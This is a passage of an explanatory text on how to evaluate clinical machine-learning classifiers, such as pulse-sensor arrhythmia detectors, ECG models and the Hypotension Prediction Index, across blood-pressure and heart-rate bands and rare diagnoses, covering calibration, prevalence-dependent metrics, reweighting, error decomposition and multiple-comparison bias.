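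Clinical trials haven't settled whether the index is worth using. Three randomized trials totaling 267 patients found less hypotension when doctors used it, but the largest trial, with 214 patients, found no difference. The favorable results might also have come from doctors paying more attention to blood pressure, which a plain pressure alarm could achieve too. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, argue that the selection may have forced the algorithm to learn almost entirely from current pressure. If so, the algorithm would need retraining, because better test data would reveal the problem without fixing it.

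The forward analysis suggests that the original AUROC was only modestly too high. Separately, when a model includes the vital sign that defines the bands, such as pressure, a high AUROC may mostly reflect that vital sign, so researchers need to test that vital sign alone on the same cases.

### One threshold in different states

In the two-band example, a single threshold of 1.5 gives very different results between bands because a fast pulse adds 1.13 to every score. Developers could instead set a separate threshold for each band so that specificity is 0.80 in both.

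| | Slow band | Fast band |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity, one threshold | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Specificity, one threshold | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity, separate thresholds | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Specificity, separate thresholds | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With one threshold for both bands, the model misses 71% of cases in the slow band and raises false alarms for 36% of negative cases in the fast band. With a separate threshold for each band, the two bands look identical. Moulaeifard and colleagues seem to have set thresholds separately in each band, so their figures correspond to the last two rows.

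Lee and Jung (2026), in *Prediction of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, tested software that uses an ECG to detect a weakly pumping heart, defined as one that ejects 40% or less of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. The software gives a score from 0 to 100, and its developers had set the threshold at 9.7 to detect about 90% of cases. Lee and Jung applied this threshold unchanged to 4,529 emergency patients at a hospital in South Korea. They then looked separately at patients with a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg and at those with a shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure) of 0.9 or more. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

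| | All patients | Systolic pressure below 90 | Shock index 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,529 | 75 | 453 |
| Patients with the condition | 531 (12%) | 10 (13%) | 103 (23%) |
| AUROC | 0.93 (0.92–0.95) | 0.89 (0.79–0.98) | 0.90 (0.85–0.94) |
| Sensitivity | 0.88 (0.86–0.91) | 0.90 (0.71–1.00) | 0.87 (0.81–0.94) |
| Specificity | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) | 0.71 (0.60–0.82) | 0.75 (0.71–0.80) |
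| Positive predictive value | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Sensitivity barely changes, but the software wrongly flags 29% of negative cases with low blood pressure, against 16% of all negative cases. The 65 negative cases with low pressure are enough to suggest that this difference is real, and the larger shock-index group shows a difference in the same direction. The software detected nine of only ten positive cases with low pressure. The reported interval for sensitivity, 0.71 to 1.00, matches the Wald method, which gives too narrow an interval for so few cases. Wilson's method gives 0.60 to 0.98, so the software might miss as many as four in ten positive cases with low pressure. Lee and Jung call their results for this group exploratory.

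The negative cases in this study were also not typical emergency patients, and probably included many people with other heart disease. Only 19% of patients with an ECG also had an ultrasound scan that recorded how well the heart was pumping, and doctors probably ordered the scan mainly when they suspected a heart problem. The false-alarm rate might therefore be lower if the hospital used the software on everyone.

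A higher threshold for unstable patients would reduce their false alarms, but it would probably also miss more cases. Ten positive cases are too few to choose that threshold reliably. With separate thresholds, a patient whose heart rate rises from 99 to 101 could also move into a new band with a different threshold, and an alarm could start or stop although nothing important had changed.

### Calibration within a band

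Whether bands should have different thresholds depends on the risk at a given score in each band. In the two-band example, 90 of the 190 recordings with a fast pulse are positive, but only 10 of the 910 with a slow pulse are. A score of 1.5 corresponds to a risk of 45% in the fast band and 3% in the slow band. The model already gives higher scores to fast-pulse recordings, but not by nearly enough to reflect the difference in risk. Raising the threshold in the fast band to equalize specificity would make this mismatch worse, because the model would raise no alarm for some fast-pulse patients with a 50% risk but would raise alarms for slow-pulse patients with a 2% risk.

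A model that outputs probabilities can be well calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated in every band. Suppose it predicts a 10% risk for each of 200 patients, 100 with low pressure and 100 with normal pressure, and the event happens to 16 of those with low pressure and 4 of those with normal pressure. The total is 20, as predicted, but the model underestimates the risk at low pressure and overestimates it at normal pressure.

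Checking calibration in a band also takes many events. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts five events in total, chance alone can easily produce anything from 1 to 10, which is between a fifth and twice the predicted number.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that AUROC measures how a model would perform if its scores were ideally calibrated, so it can overstate how reliable the actual scores are. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless. They also show that a model doesn't need to be calibrated everywhere to support good decisions. If a hospital treats patients whose risk is above 10%, patients' scores only need to be above 0.10 when their risk is above 10%, and below it otherwise.

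If a band differs from the training data only in how common the condition is, developers can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule. They convert each probability to odds, multiply by the odds of the condition in the band, and divide by its odds in the training data. For example, developers often train medical models on balanced data, in which half of the cases are positive and the odds are therefore 1. A score of 0.60 from such a model means odds of 1.5. In a band with a prevalence of 10%, where the odds of the condition are 1 to 9, the corrected odds are 1.5 × 1/9, or 0.17, which is a risk of 14%.

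This correction assumes that the model's inputs have the same distribution in both groups for patients with the condition, and also for patients without it. That assumption is doubtful for physiological states, because they can alter the signal. If they do, developers would have to fit a new correction to cases from the band, which would require enough positive cases.

### Measures that change with prevalence

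In the ECG study, the software ranks patients less well when the shock index is high (AUROC 0.90, against 0.93 overall). Its positive predictive value is still higher in that group (0.51 against 0.42), as is its area under the precision-recall curve (0.80 against 0.74), mainly because the condition is about twice as common there (23% against 12%). With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 12%, the positive predictive value would be 0.32.

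A classifier that guesses at random has an area under the precision-recall curve about equal to the prevalence. An area of 0.30 is therefore very good for a condition that affects 1% of patients but no better than guessing for one that affects 30%.

The Brier score also depends on prevalence. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Giving every patient the group's average risk, p, produces a Brier score of p × (1 − p). This is 0.01 at a prevalence of 1% and 0.25 at 50%, so a low Brier score may mean only that the event is rare. The last column in the table gives this baseline for some of the groups in the Amsterdam study.

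| Group | Event rate | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Brier score | Brier score if everyone gets the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 17% | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Hypertension | 23% | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Age 70 or over | 25% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Severe kidney disease | 42% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

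The model reduces the Brier score relative to the baseline by about 18% in severe kidney disease and 15% over all visits, so it performs similarly in both. The raw scores could mislead a reader because severe kidney disease has both the best precision-recall area and the worst Brier score. Selder and colleagues warn that the differences in Brier score largely reflect event rates and are not evidence of poor calibration in a subgroup. However, they checked calibration only for the whole group, so it could still be poor in some subgroups.

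The choice of test cases can distort predictive values even more. Developers of the Hypotension Prediction Index reported a positive predictive value of 93% at a threshold of 39, while a later study reported 13% at a threshold of 85, although a higher threshold should normally raise this value. Both studies selected events and non-events separately, so their prevalence depended on how they sampled. Enevoldsen and Vistisen warn against reading either figure as the chance that a monitored patient will develop hypotension. Mulder and colleagues, who followed patients through surgery, found a more realistic 32% for the default alarm.

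### What reweighting can and cannot fix

Even the best possible model can perform differently in two bands, so Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which comparisons should still give equal results for such a model, depending on how the groups differ.

| How the bands differ | What should be equal for the best possible model |
|---|---|
| Patients' characteristics differ, but the same characteristics carry the same risk | Results among patients with the same characteristics, and the observed risk at a given score |
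| The condition is more common in one band but looks the same in both | Sensitivity and specificity, if the model doesn't use the band |
| The condition looks different, or the same characteristics carry a different risk | Only the observed risk at a given score, and only if the model uses the band |

The last row probably describes blood pressure and heart rate best. In that case, sensitivity and specificity can differ between bands even if the model uses the data as well as possible. Calibration is a better test of whether the model is flawed. If the same score corresponds to a different risk in each band, the model is missing information that the vital sign could supply.

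When bands differ in their mix of patients, researchers can reweight the test cases to make the mixes match. Suppose a classifier for atrial fibrillation has a specificity of 0.95 for sinus rhythms and 0.70 for rhythms driven by a pacemaker. If 40% of negative cases in the slow band and 10% in the fast band have a pacemaker rhythm, specificity is 0.85 in the slow band and 0.93 in the fast band. Reweighting the fast band so that pacemaker rhythms also make up 40% of its negative cases lowers its specificity to 0.85. This removes the gap, so heart rate itself has no effect on specificity in this example.

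A gap can still be a problem for patients when its cause is known. Staff would see false alarms for 15% of negative recordings in the slow band, but developers would know to work on pacemaker rhythms instead of slow heart rates.

Reweighting works only if both bands contain the same kinds of cases. Correctly labelled sinus tachycardia doesn't exist below 100 beats a minute, so no weights can make the slow and fast bands match on that rhythm. Reweighting also reduces the effective size of a small sample. If one of ten positive cases is severe and researchers weight it to count for half of the total, the ten cases carry about as much information as 3.6 equally weighted ones. A pressure band with perhaps two ventricular tachycardia patients has too few cases for reweighting to help.

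Reweighting can correct only for recorded characteristics, and it can't make up for cases that are missing altogether. For example, reweighting the original data for the Hypotension Prediction Index can't show how often it raises false alarms at 70 mmHg, because the data contain no negative cases at that pressure.

The pulse-sensor benchmark may have a similar problem, because only patients with an arterial catheter have blood-pressure readings. Pfohl and colleagues show that this kind of selection does little harm if it depends only on characteristics that the model uses. The best possible model would stay calibrated in patients without catheters if doctors place catheters based only on such characteristics, but it might not if the arrhythmia itself also affects their decision. The pressure-band results can't show which is true, because they include no patients without a catheter.

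## When the model really is worse on a rare class or in a given state

Some gaps between bands remain after researchers account for small numbers and case mix. The signal may carry less information in one state, the training data or labels may be poor, or the model's design may not suit the state. More data helps with only some of these problems, so developers need to identify the cause before collecting more recordings.

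### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available measurements would make. The other two parts depend on what would happen if developers trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of patients. Bias is the extra error of the models' average prediction, which can differ from the best possible prediction if the model is too simple. Variance is the extra error that a single model makes because its training sample moved its predictions away from that average.

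Suppose 70% of the patients whose slow pulse looks a certain way have atrial fibrillation. The best possible score for them is 0.70. If the models' scores average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the expected Brier score is

0.70 × 0.30 (noise) + (0.70 − 0.50)² (bias) + 0.20² (variance) = 0.21 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.29.

More training patients would reduce the variance, and a more flexible model could reduce the bias. Only another measurement, such as an ECG, would reduce the noise.

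Chen and colleagues prove that the gap in error between two groups is the sum of the gaps in noise, bias and variance. The proof covers average squared error and, with weights on the terms, the error rate, the share of missed cases and the share of false alarms. Yes-or-no predictions need the weights because variance sometimes reduces their error. When the majority prediction is wrong, a model that predicts the opposite is right. The proof doesn't cover AUROC, although noise, bias and variance can all lower that too. It follows that when noise differs between two groups, no model can do equally well in both unless developers collect new information or accept worse predictions for the group with less noise.

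The researchers tested this with a model that predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel, the hospital that also supplied the pulse recordings. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), but the model's error rates for them were very different. Some gaps between ethnic groups narrowed as the training set grew, which suggests that variance contributed to them. Another model predicted income from census data. The gap between women and men in the share of high earners it missed fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. A fitted curve suggested that a gap of about 0.04 would remain with unlimited data.

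### How a patient's state changes the pulse wave

A pulse sensor detects the extra blood that enters the fingertip with each beat. When the small arteries tighten, as in the cold, after blood loss or under drugs that raise blood pressure, less blood enters and the recorded wave shrinks. Noise from the sensor and movement doesn't shrink, so it hides fine details such as the notch after the main peak. Stiff arteries carry the pulse wave faster, so its echo from the lower body returns sooner and can merge with the main peak. The same rhythm can therefore look different in two patients, or in one patient on different days.

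Heart rate also affects the pulse signal. After a short gap between beats, the heart has had little time to fill, so the next pulse is weak. In atrial fibrillation, some beats are too weak to produce a pulse at the finger, and the sensor then records one long gap where an ECG would show two shorter ones.

Signal processing can remove more detail from fast pulses than from slow ones. Moulaeifard and colleagues use a filter that keeps frequencies between 0.5 and 8 cycles a second. The shape of a repeating wave depends on its harmonics, which are its basic frequency and the whole-number multiples of it. The filter keeps eight harmonics of a pulse of 60 beats a minute, but only two of a pulse of 180, at 3 and 6 cycles a second. After filtering, a very fast pulse is a smooth wave with little detail.

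Fast, regular rhythms are hard to tell apart. Sinus tachycardia, supraventricular tachycardia, some atrial flutter and much ventricular tachycardia all produce evenly spaced pulses, so a network can distinguish them only by rate and wave shape. Junctional rhythm and sinus bradycardia present a similar problem at slow rates. Atrial fibrillation is easier to identify because its pulses remain unevenly spaced when the wave shape changes.

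The benchmark may show such an effect at low blood pressure. The combined score for the four sinus rhythms has an AUROC of 0.88 in the low band, against 0.95 to 0.97 in the other four bands, and a sensitivity of 0.77, against at least 0.97. Detection of atrial fibrillation and flutter together hardly changes, so the network probably confuses sinus rhythm with something else, such as a pacemaker rhythm. The AUROC for rhythms in which a pacemaker drives both the upper and lower chambers is also lowest at low pressure (0.82, against 0.96 to 0.99). But only about 13 test patients should have both that rhythm and a pressure recording, so this is weak evidence.

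### Atrial fibrillation at slow heart rates

Moulaeifard and colleagues suggest that the AUROC for atrial fibrillation rises with heart rate, from 0.88 to 0.97, because timing patterns are less distinct at low rates. A slow recording contains fewer beats, but the difference in beat count looks too small to explain the rise in AUROC.

A 30-second segment contains about 24 gaps between beats at 50 beats a minute and about 59 at 120. The standard deviation estimated from n gaps has a relative error of roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 15% for 24 gaps and 9% for 59. If the gaps vary by 20% of their average in atrial fibrillation and by 5% in sinus rhythm, the two rhythms would still be easy to tell apart in a slow segment. The measured variation would usually be between 17% and 23% in atrial fibrillation and between 4% and 6% in sinus rhythm.

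The external test is also hard to reconcile with an explanation based on the number of beats. Its recordings last 10 seconds, so they contain fewer than 25 beats at any heart rate below 150, but the network reached an AUROC of 0.97 for atrial fibrillation. The comparison isn't exact, because the patients and the other rhythms in that dataset are different.

The atrial flutter results also give the explanation little support. In the simplest task, the AUROC for flutter rises with heart rate, from 0.74 to 0.86. In the 13-rhythm task, it is 0.83 in the slow and fast bands and 0.76 in the middle one.

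Chance could account for part of the trend. If only 20 of the roughly 226 test patients with atrial fibrillation had slow segments, the standard error in that band would be about 0.05, and the gap of 0.08 from the middle band would be less than two standard errors. The patients with slow segments may also be unusual. Drugs, or disease in the heart's conduction system, often slow atrial fibrillation. If no signals from the upper chambers get through, a backup pacemaker lower in the heart takes over and the pulse becomes regular. No network could detect atrial fibrillation from a regular pulse like that, however many examples it was trained on, so this part of the error would be noise.

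Researchers could test whether the number of beats matters by cutting the fast segments to 25 beats and scoring them again. If the AUROC stayed near 0.97, they would have to look for the cause in the patients or in the mix of other rhythms.

### A radar monitor above its working range

A patient's vital sign sometimes falls outside the range that a device can handle. Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assess Heartbeat Observability for mmWave Heart-Rate Sensing*, built a network that estimates heart rate from radar reflections off the chest. It also scores how readable the heartbeat is in each 25-second window, so that a monitor can discard poor windows. They trained it on simulated signals and tested it on real recordings, including 1,408 windows from 110 people at rest and after exercise.

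A window counted as readable if the strongest peak in the heartbeat range of frequencies was within 2.4 beats a minute of the true rate. The AUROC measures how well the score picks out readable windows, not how accurate the heart-rate estimates are.

| True heart rate (beats a minute) | Windows | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 661 | 0.92 |
| 70–90 | 533 | 0.88 |
| 90–110 | 160 | 0.84 |
| Above 110 | 54 | 0.33 |

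At heart rates above 110 beats a minute, unreadable windows scored higher than readable ones about two-thirds of the time. The network's search for a heartbeat covers only 0.8 to 2.0 cycles a second, or 48 to 120 beats a minute. If the true rate is 130, the strongest peak in that range must come from something else, such as a multiple of the breathing rate. The window then counts as unreadable, but it could still get a high score if the peak is tall and clean.

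For rates above 120 this is bias, since the network can't report 130 no matter how much data developers train it on. Developers would have to widen its output range. Hu and colleagues caution that 54 windows are too few for firm conclusions and that the group mixes rates inside and outside the range. The windows also overlap by 15 seconds, and each person supplied only about six windows after exercise, so all 54 may come from fewer than ten people. Separate results for 110 to 120 beats a minute would show whether the score also fails within the range.

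The working range can't explain the smaller decline from 0.92 to 0.84. Exercise might, because the AUROC was 0.91 at rest and 0.76 after exercise, when people breathe harder and may move more.

### Why training neglects rare rhythms

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of error that developers usually average over all training examples. The pulse benchmark uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. About one in 4,900 of the segments used is ventricular tachycardia. A network that did not use the signal and always gave this rhythm a probability of 1 in 4,900 would have an average loss of only 0.002 for it. Sinus rhythm makes up 63% of the segments, and always giving it a probability of 0.63 would result in a loss of 0.66. Learning to recognize sinus rhythm perfectly would therefore reduce the loss more than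 300 times as much as learning to recognize ventricular tachycardia perfectly. Each training step uses 512 segments, so only about one step in ten includes any ventricular tachycardia.

The seven training folds should contain about 37 patients with this rhythm. If the patients from the first release dominate, as they seem to, about 11 of them supply nine-tenths of the segments. The network can reduce its loss by memorizing those patients' pulse shapes, including the effects of arterial stiffness and finger-clip fit, which doesn't help it recognize the rhythm in anyone else. Testing on separate patients reveals this problem but doesn't prevent it.

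Chance also affects which version of the network researchers keep. Moulaeifard and colleagues kept the version that scored best on the eighth fold, probably by an average AUROC that counts all 13 rhythms equally. That fold should contain about five patients with ventricular tachycardia and one or two with multifocal atrial tachycardia. The rarest rhythms therefore have a large influence on this choice, even though they have almost none on the training steps.

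### Common and rare diagnoses in CODE-II

A network can sometimes learn a rare condition from very few patients. *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2025) describes 2.7 million ECGs from 2.1 million patients of a Brazilian telehealth service. Cardiologists labelled the ECGs using 66 diagnoses. The researchers trained a network on these ECGs and tested it on 8,475 other patients, chosen partly to include rare diagnoses.

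| Diagnosis | Training patients | Test cases | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 906,405 | 3,398 | 0.959 | 0.93 |
| Left atrial enlargement | 187,983 | 912 | 0.898 | 0.53 |
| First-degree heart block | 59,409 | 402 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Sinus pause | 42 | 20 | 0.833 | 0.02 |
| Biventricular hypertrophy | 39 | 14 | 0.961 | 0.08 |
| Digitalis effect | 30 | 28 | 0.926 | 0.12 |
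| Dextrocardia | 22 | 19 | 0.998 | 0.45 |

In dextrocardia the heart lies on the right side of the chest, which reverses parts of the ECG so clearly that 22 patients were enough for the network to learn to detect it. The network did worse on left atrial enlargement despite having 188,000 patients with it, so more of them would probably help little. That diagnosis rests on small differences in one wave, and cardiologists may disagree about borderline cases. Reviewers fully agreed on only 74% of the test ECGs.

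Low prevalence explains much of the difference in precision-recall area. Suppose a network detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 0.3% of everyone else. Its precision is 0.92 if 4% of patients have the condition, but 0.37 if only 0.22% do, as with dextrocardia in the test set. The network ranks patients with dextrocardia above those without it more reliably than it does for any other diagnosis in the table, so the precision-recall area of 0.45 doesn't mean that it detects the condition poorly.

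Abreu and colleagues suggest dividing the area under the precision-recall curve by the prevalence, the score a random classifier would get. By that measure, the network scores about 200 times chance on dextrocardia but only 2.3 times chance on normal ECGs. The ratio favors rare diagnoses, because it can't exceed 2.5 at a prevalence of 40%.

The model's weakness on sinus pause, a gap in which the heart skips one or more beats, is more likely to be real. The 95% interval for the AUROC on this diagnosis is 0.74 to 0.91, well below the average of 0.978 over all 66 diagnoses.

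A network can also rank a rare diagnosis well and still miss nearly every case because its threshold is too high. At thresholds chosen on separate validation data, the network detected about 2 of the 19 dextrocardia cases and none of the 32 cases of multifocal atrial tachycardia, even though its AUROC for multifocal atrial tachycardia was 0.994. Only six patients in the validation data had dextrocardia, which was about 200 times more common in the test set. Another way of choosing the threshold for multifocal atrial tachycardia gave a far lower value, at which the network detected all 32 cases with a specificity of 0.95.

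The deep network in the pulse benchmark had an AUROC of 0.84 for multifocal atrial tachycardia. The datasets differ too much to compare this directly with ECG results. But an ECG shows where each beat starts and a pulse recording doesn't, so some of the gap between pulse and ECG models is probably due to noise that more pulse recordings couldn't remove.

### Labels that are late or too broad

One nurse's note can label 30 segments in the pulse dataset. Nearly all of these labels are right if the patient was in atrial fibrillation all day. But if a run of ventricular tachycardia lasted two minutes, only 4 of the segments contain it and the other 26 are mislabeled.

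Wrong positive labels lower the measured AUROC of even a perfect classifier. If a share q of the positive labels is right and the rest belong to segments that look like ordinary negative cases, then

measured AUROC = q × true AUROC + (1 − q) × 0.5.

With half of the ventricular tachycardia labels wrong, a perfect classifier would have a measured AUROC of 0.75, which is the benchmark's overall figure for that class. The network may therefore be better than its measured AUROC. But the same errors in the training data may also have taught it to treat these patients' ordinary pulses as ventricular tachycardia. Episodes that the nurses missed affect the AUROC less because they are a tiny part of a very large negative group.

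Collecting more data with the same kind of notes wouldn't correct the test labels. But most of the patients have an ECG from the same time, and all the ventricular tachycardia segments together last less than 11 hours, so cardiologists could check every segment.

A similar problem may explain the poor result for sinus pause in CODE-II. An examination has up to four recordings of 7 to 12 seconds each, and in training each recording carries all the examination's labels. If the heart pauses during only one of them, the others train the network to label a steady rhythm as a pause. In testing, the researchers average the network's scores over the recordings, which could lower a correct high score from the one that shows the pause.

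Labels can also be too broad. Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, tested networks on PTB-XL, a dataset of 21,837 ECGs that groups 44 diagnoses into 24 subclasses and 5 broad classes, such as conduction disturbance. The type of deep network that the pulse benchmark later used had an average AUROC of 0.94 on the 44 diagnoses and 0.93 on the 5 broad classes. A good result for a broad class can hide poor results for a rare type within it, a problem known as hidden stratification. In the pulse benchmark, only one in 740 segments in the combined sinus class is sinus arrhythmia, so a network could miss all of these without visibly changing the combined result.

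### Reweighting, oversampling and worst-group training

Developers often give a rare class more influence by multiplying its loss (reweighting) or repeating its cases (oversampling). For ventricular tachycardia segments to count as much as all the others, each would need a weight of about 4,900. Around 37 training patients, and mainly 11 of them, would then account for half of the loss on that rhythm. The network would be more likely to memorize these patients, because neither method adds new ones.

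Both methods also damage calibration. If developers repeat every positive case k times, they multiply the odds of the condition in the training data by k, and a well-fitted network will overstate the odds by the same factor. If k is 4,900, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a real risk of about 0.02%, and a score of 0.90 to about 0.18%. The AUROC wouldn't reveal this. Developers can divide the odds by k afterwards, but they still need enough real cases to check the result.

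The largest comparison of such methods on medical records concerns groups of patients, not rare diagnoses. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used three hospital databases and five prediction tasks, with patients grouped by age, sex and ethnicity. It compared standard training on everyone with separate models for each group and with balanced sampling, which draws equally from each group. It also tested selecting whichever model did best in its worst group, and worst-group training, which puts more weight on groups where the model is doing badly.

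Few of these methods beat standard training. In the largest database, the model with standard training predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.73 in both the youngest and the oldest age groups. Worst-group training lowered the AUROC further in the younger age groups. Balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, and separate models improved calibration for patients under 45. But selecting models by their worst group's AUROC made calibration worse overall.

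Pfohl and colleagues conclude that real improvement may require more patients from the affected groups, or extra measurements that reduce noise. They note that their datasets were large and that the methods might help more with small or extremely unbalanced data. The smallest ethnic group in their largest database had 8,189 patients, about 150 times the number with ventricular tachycardia in the pulse dataset. Their results therefore don't rule out a benefit for rare rhythms.

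Worst-group training has a further drawback for vital signs. In the 2022 study, the groups with the highest loss were mostly those with the most events, regardless of their AUROC. Applying the method to blood-pressure bands might therefore just put more weight on the band with the most events.

### Finding new cases and pretraining

Experts can find more real cases with the same amount of labelling if the records aren't chosen at random. Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records*, propose choosing records using an easily obtained but imperfect sign of the condition, such as a billing code. In their example, 10% of patients have the condition, and the sign is present in 40% of those with it and 5% of those without it. Experts who label 250 patients with the sign and 250 without it can expect to find 134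 cases. With random selection, they would have to label 1,340 patients to expect as many.

For a very rare condition, the same plan raises the odds of a case in the sample about fourfold. If the sign were present in only 1% of patients without the condition, the odds would rise about twentyfold, so a specific sign helps more than a sensitive one. For ventricular tachycardia, hospitals could use bedside ECG monitor alarms as the sign. Researchers who test a model on such a sample have to weight each patient by the inverse of their chance of selection. Otherwise, the results misrepresent performance on ordinary patients.

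Pretraining means training a network on a large dataset and then adjusting it on a smaller one. Abreu and colleagues pretrained a network on CODE-II and adjusted it on two outside ECG datasets, from Germany and China. Averaged over all tests, including some with only 5% or 10% of the German training data, its AUROC was 0.907, 8.7% higher than for the same network without pretraining. It also did better than a network pretrained on 9.1 million ECGs, more than three times as many as in CODE-II. Abreu and colleagues attribute this mainly to CODE-II's better labels and additional diagnoses. These results are averages over many diagnoses, so they don't show how much pretraining helps with a condition that only a few dozen patients have.

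### Tests that tell the causes apart

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training patients. Chen and colleagues fit it with

error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is what remains with unlimited data. Suppose the error in the slow band is 0.30 with 100 patients, 0.20 with 400 and 0.15 with 1,600. Each fourfold increase halves the part above 0.10, so δ is 0.10. If δ is also 0.10 in the fast band, more data will close the gap. If it is 0.04 there, a gap of 0.06 will remain. The researchers warn that δ is hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size.

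The learning curve for a rare class has to be plotted against the number of patients with the condition. In CODE-II, the average AUROC was 0.951 after training on a public subset of 15,000 patients and 0.978 after training on the full dataset. This small difference doesn't show that the other patients are unnecessary, because the subset contains 0.7% of all patients but 30 of the 44 ECGs with digitalis effect and 38 of the 48 with isorhythmic dissociation, another rare diagnosis. In the pulse benchmark, atrial fibrillation has about 790 training patients, enough to train networks on 100, 200, 400 and all of them and test each network in the slow band. Ventricular tachycardia has about 37, too few for a useful curve.

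Developers can also train the same network several times from different random seeds. Abreu and colleagues did this three times for each dataset size and found that results varied more when the training set was small. To measure the full variance, developers also need to draw a new sample of training patients each time, because a new seed doesn't change which patients are in the training data.

Comparing two models on the same test cases is informative even when the amount of noise is unknown, because the noise is the same for both. In the pulse benchmark, the small network had an AUROC of 0.83 for junctional rhythm and the deep network had 0.62. Unless the small network was lucky with the 16 or so test patients, the pulse wave must contain information that the deep network didn't use, and noise can't explain the deep network's lower score.

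Testing on external data can show whether a network has learned patterns specific to one hospital, but a failure there may have a trivial cause. The benchmark's external recordings have 100 samples a second, while the training data have 125. If the researchers didn't convert the recordings to the same rate, the network would process a pulse of 80 beats a minute as if it were 100. That could contribute to the fall in AUROC for sinus rhythm from 0.93 to 0.83, because the network would misclassify some normal rhythms as fast ones. It would have little effect on detecting atrial fibrillation, because the intervals between beats would still be irregular.

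To tell whether the pulse network fails because of a weak signal or bad labels, researchers could train a second network on the ECGs recorded at the same time as the pulse. If the ECG network does well in a band where the pulse network fails, the labels are probably sound and the pulse lacks information. If both fail, the labels are the more likely cause.

Developers can train a network on one band alone to test whether the general model loses accuracy in that band by also fitting the others. If a network trained only on slow recordings beats the general one on new slow recordings, the general one does lose accuracy this way, and a more flexible design might avoid it. More often the specialized network does worse because it has fewer patients to learn from. Chen and colleagues found that training separate models for each group raised the error in every group. Developers can measure how much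 of the increase in error comes from the smaller sample by training a third network on as many patients as the specialized one had, drawn from all bands.

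## Comparing many bands and classes at once

The pulse-sensor benchmark has 13 rhythms and eight bands of blood pressure and heart rate. Moulaeifard and colleagues left seven of the 104 combinations empty for lack of samples, so their tables contain 97 AUROCs for these bands, plus 103 by sex, weight and ethnicity. The lowest of these 200 AUROCs will look bad even if the network works equally well for every rhythm and group. Before looking for the cause of a gap, researchers need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

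### The gap between the best and worst band

Suppose five bands all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard error of 0.10. On average, the highest estimate will be 0.23 above the lowest. This expected gap is 2.33 standard errors, and it increases with the number of bands.

| Bands with equal true AUROC | Expected gap, standard error 0.02 | Standard error 0.05 | Standard error 0.10 |
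|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Even if the bands really differ, the measured gap tends to be larger than the true one. The extremes usually come from the smallest groups. The lowest of the benchmark's 200 AUROCs is 0.18, for junctional rhythm in patients of normal weight. The test folds contain only about 16 patients with that rhythm, split among the weight groups.

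In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six ways of summarizing how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the variance and the gap and ratio between the best and worst groups. They simulated 5,000 people, divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

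This also makes comparisons of gaps across vital signs misleading. The benchmark has five pressure bands but only three heart-rate bands, and 39% of its patients have pressure recordings while 96% have heart rates. If each patient belonged to only one band per vital sign, chance alone would make the gap between the best and worst pressure bands nearly three times as large as the gap between the best and worst heart-rate bands.

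### Subtracting the expected noise

For the variance, Lum and colleagues derived an exact formula for the overstatement. Sampling variance is the square of a group's standard error. On average,

observed variance between groups = true variance + average sampling variance.

Researchers can therefore estimate the true variance by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance and setting any negative result to zero. Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s, for example to measure how much results vary across medical trials.

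The AUROC for supraventricular tachycardia was 0.93, 0.62, 0.47 and 0.86 in the four pressure bands with results. These values have a mean of 0.72 and a sample variance of 0.045. Of the 193 patients with this rhythm, about 39 should be in the test folds, and about 15 of those should have pressure recordings, or roughly four per band. With four patients and an AUROC of 0.72, the simple formula gives a sampling variance of 0.021. Chance would therefore account for nearly half of the observed variance, leaving about 0.024 for real differences between bands.

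The same calculation for three rhythms gives:

| Rhythm | Pressure bands | Patients per band (estimate) | Observed variance | Expected from sampling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 4 | 4 | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3 | 1.4 | 0.083 | 0.057 | 0.026 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 5 | 18 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0 |

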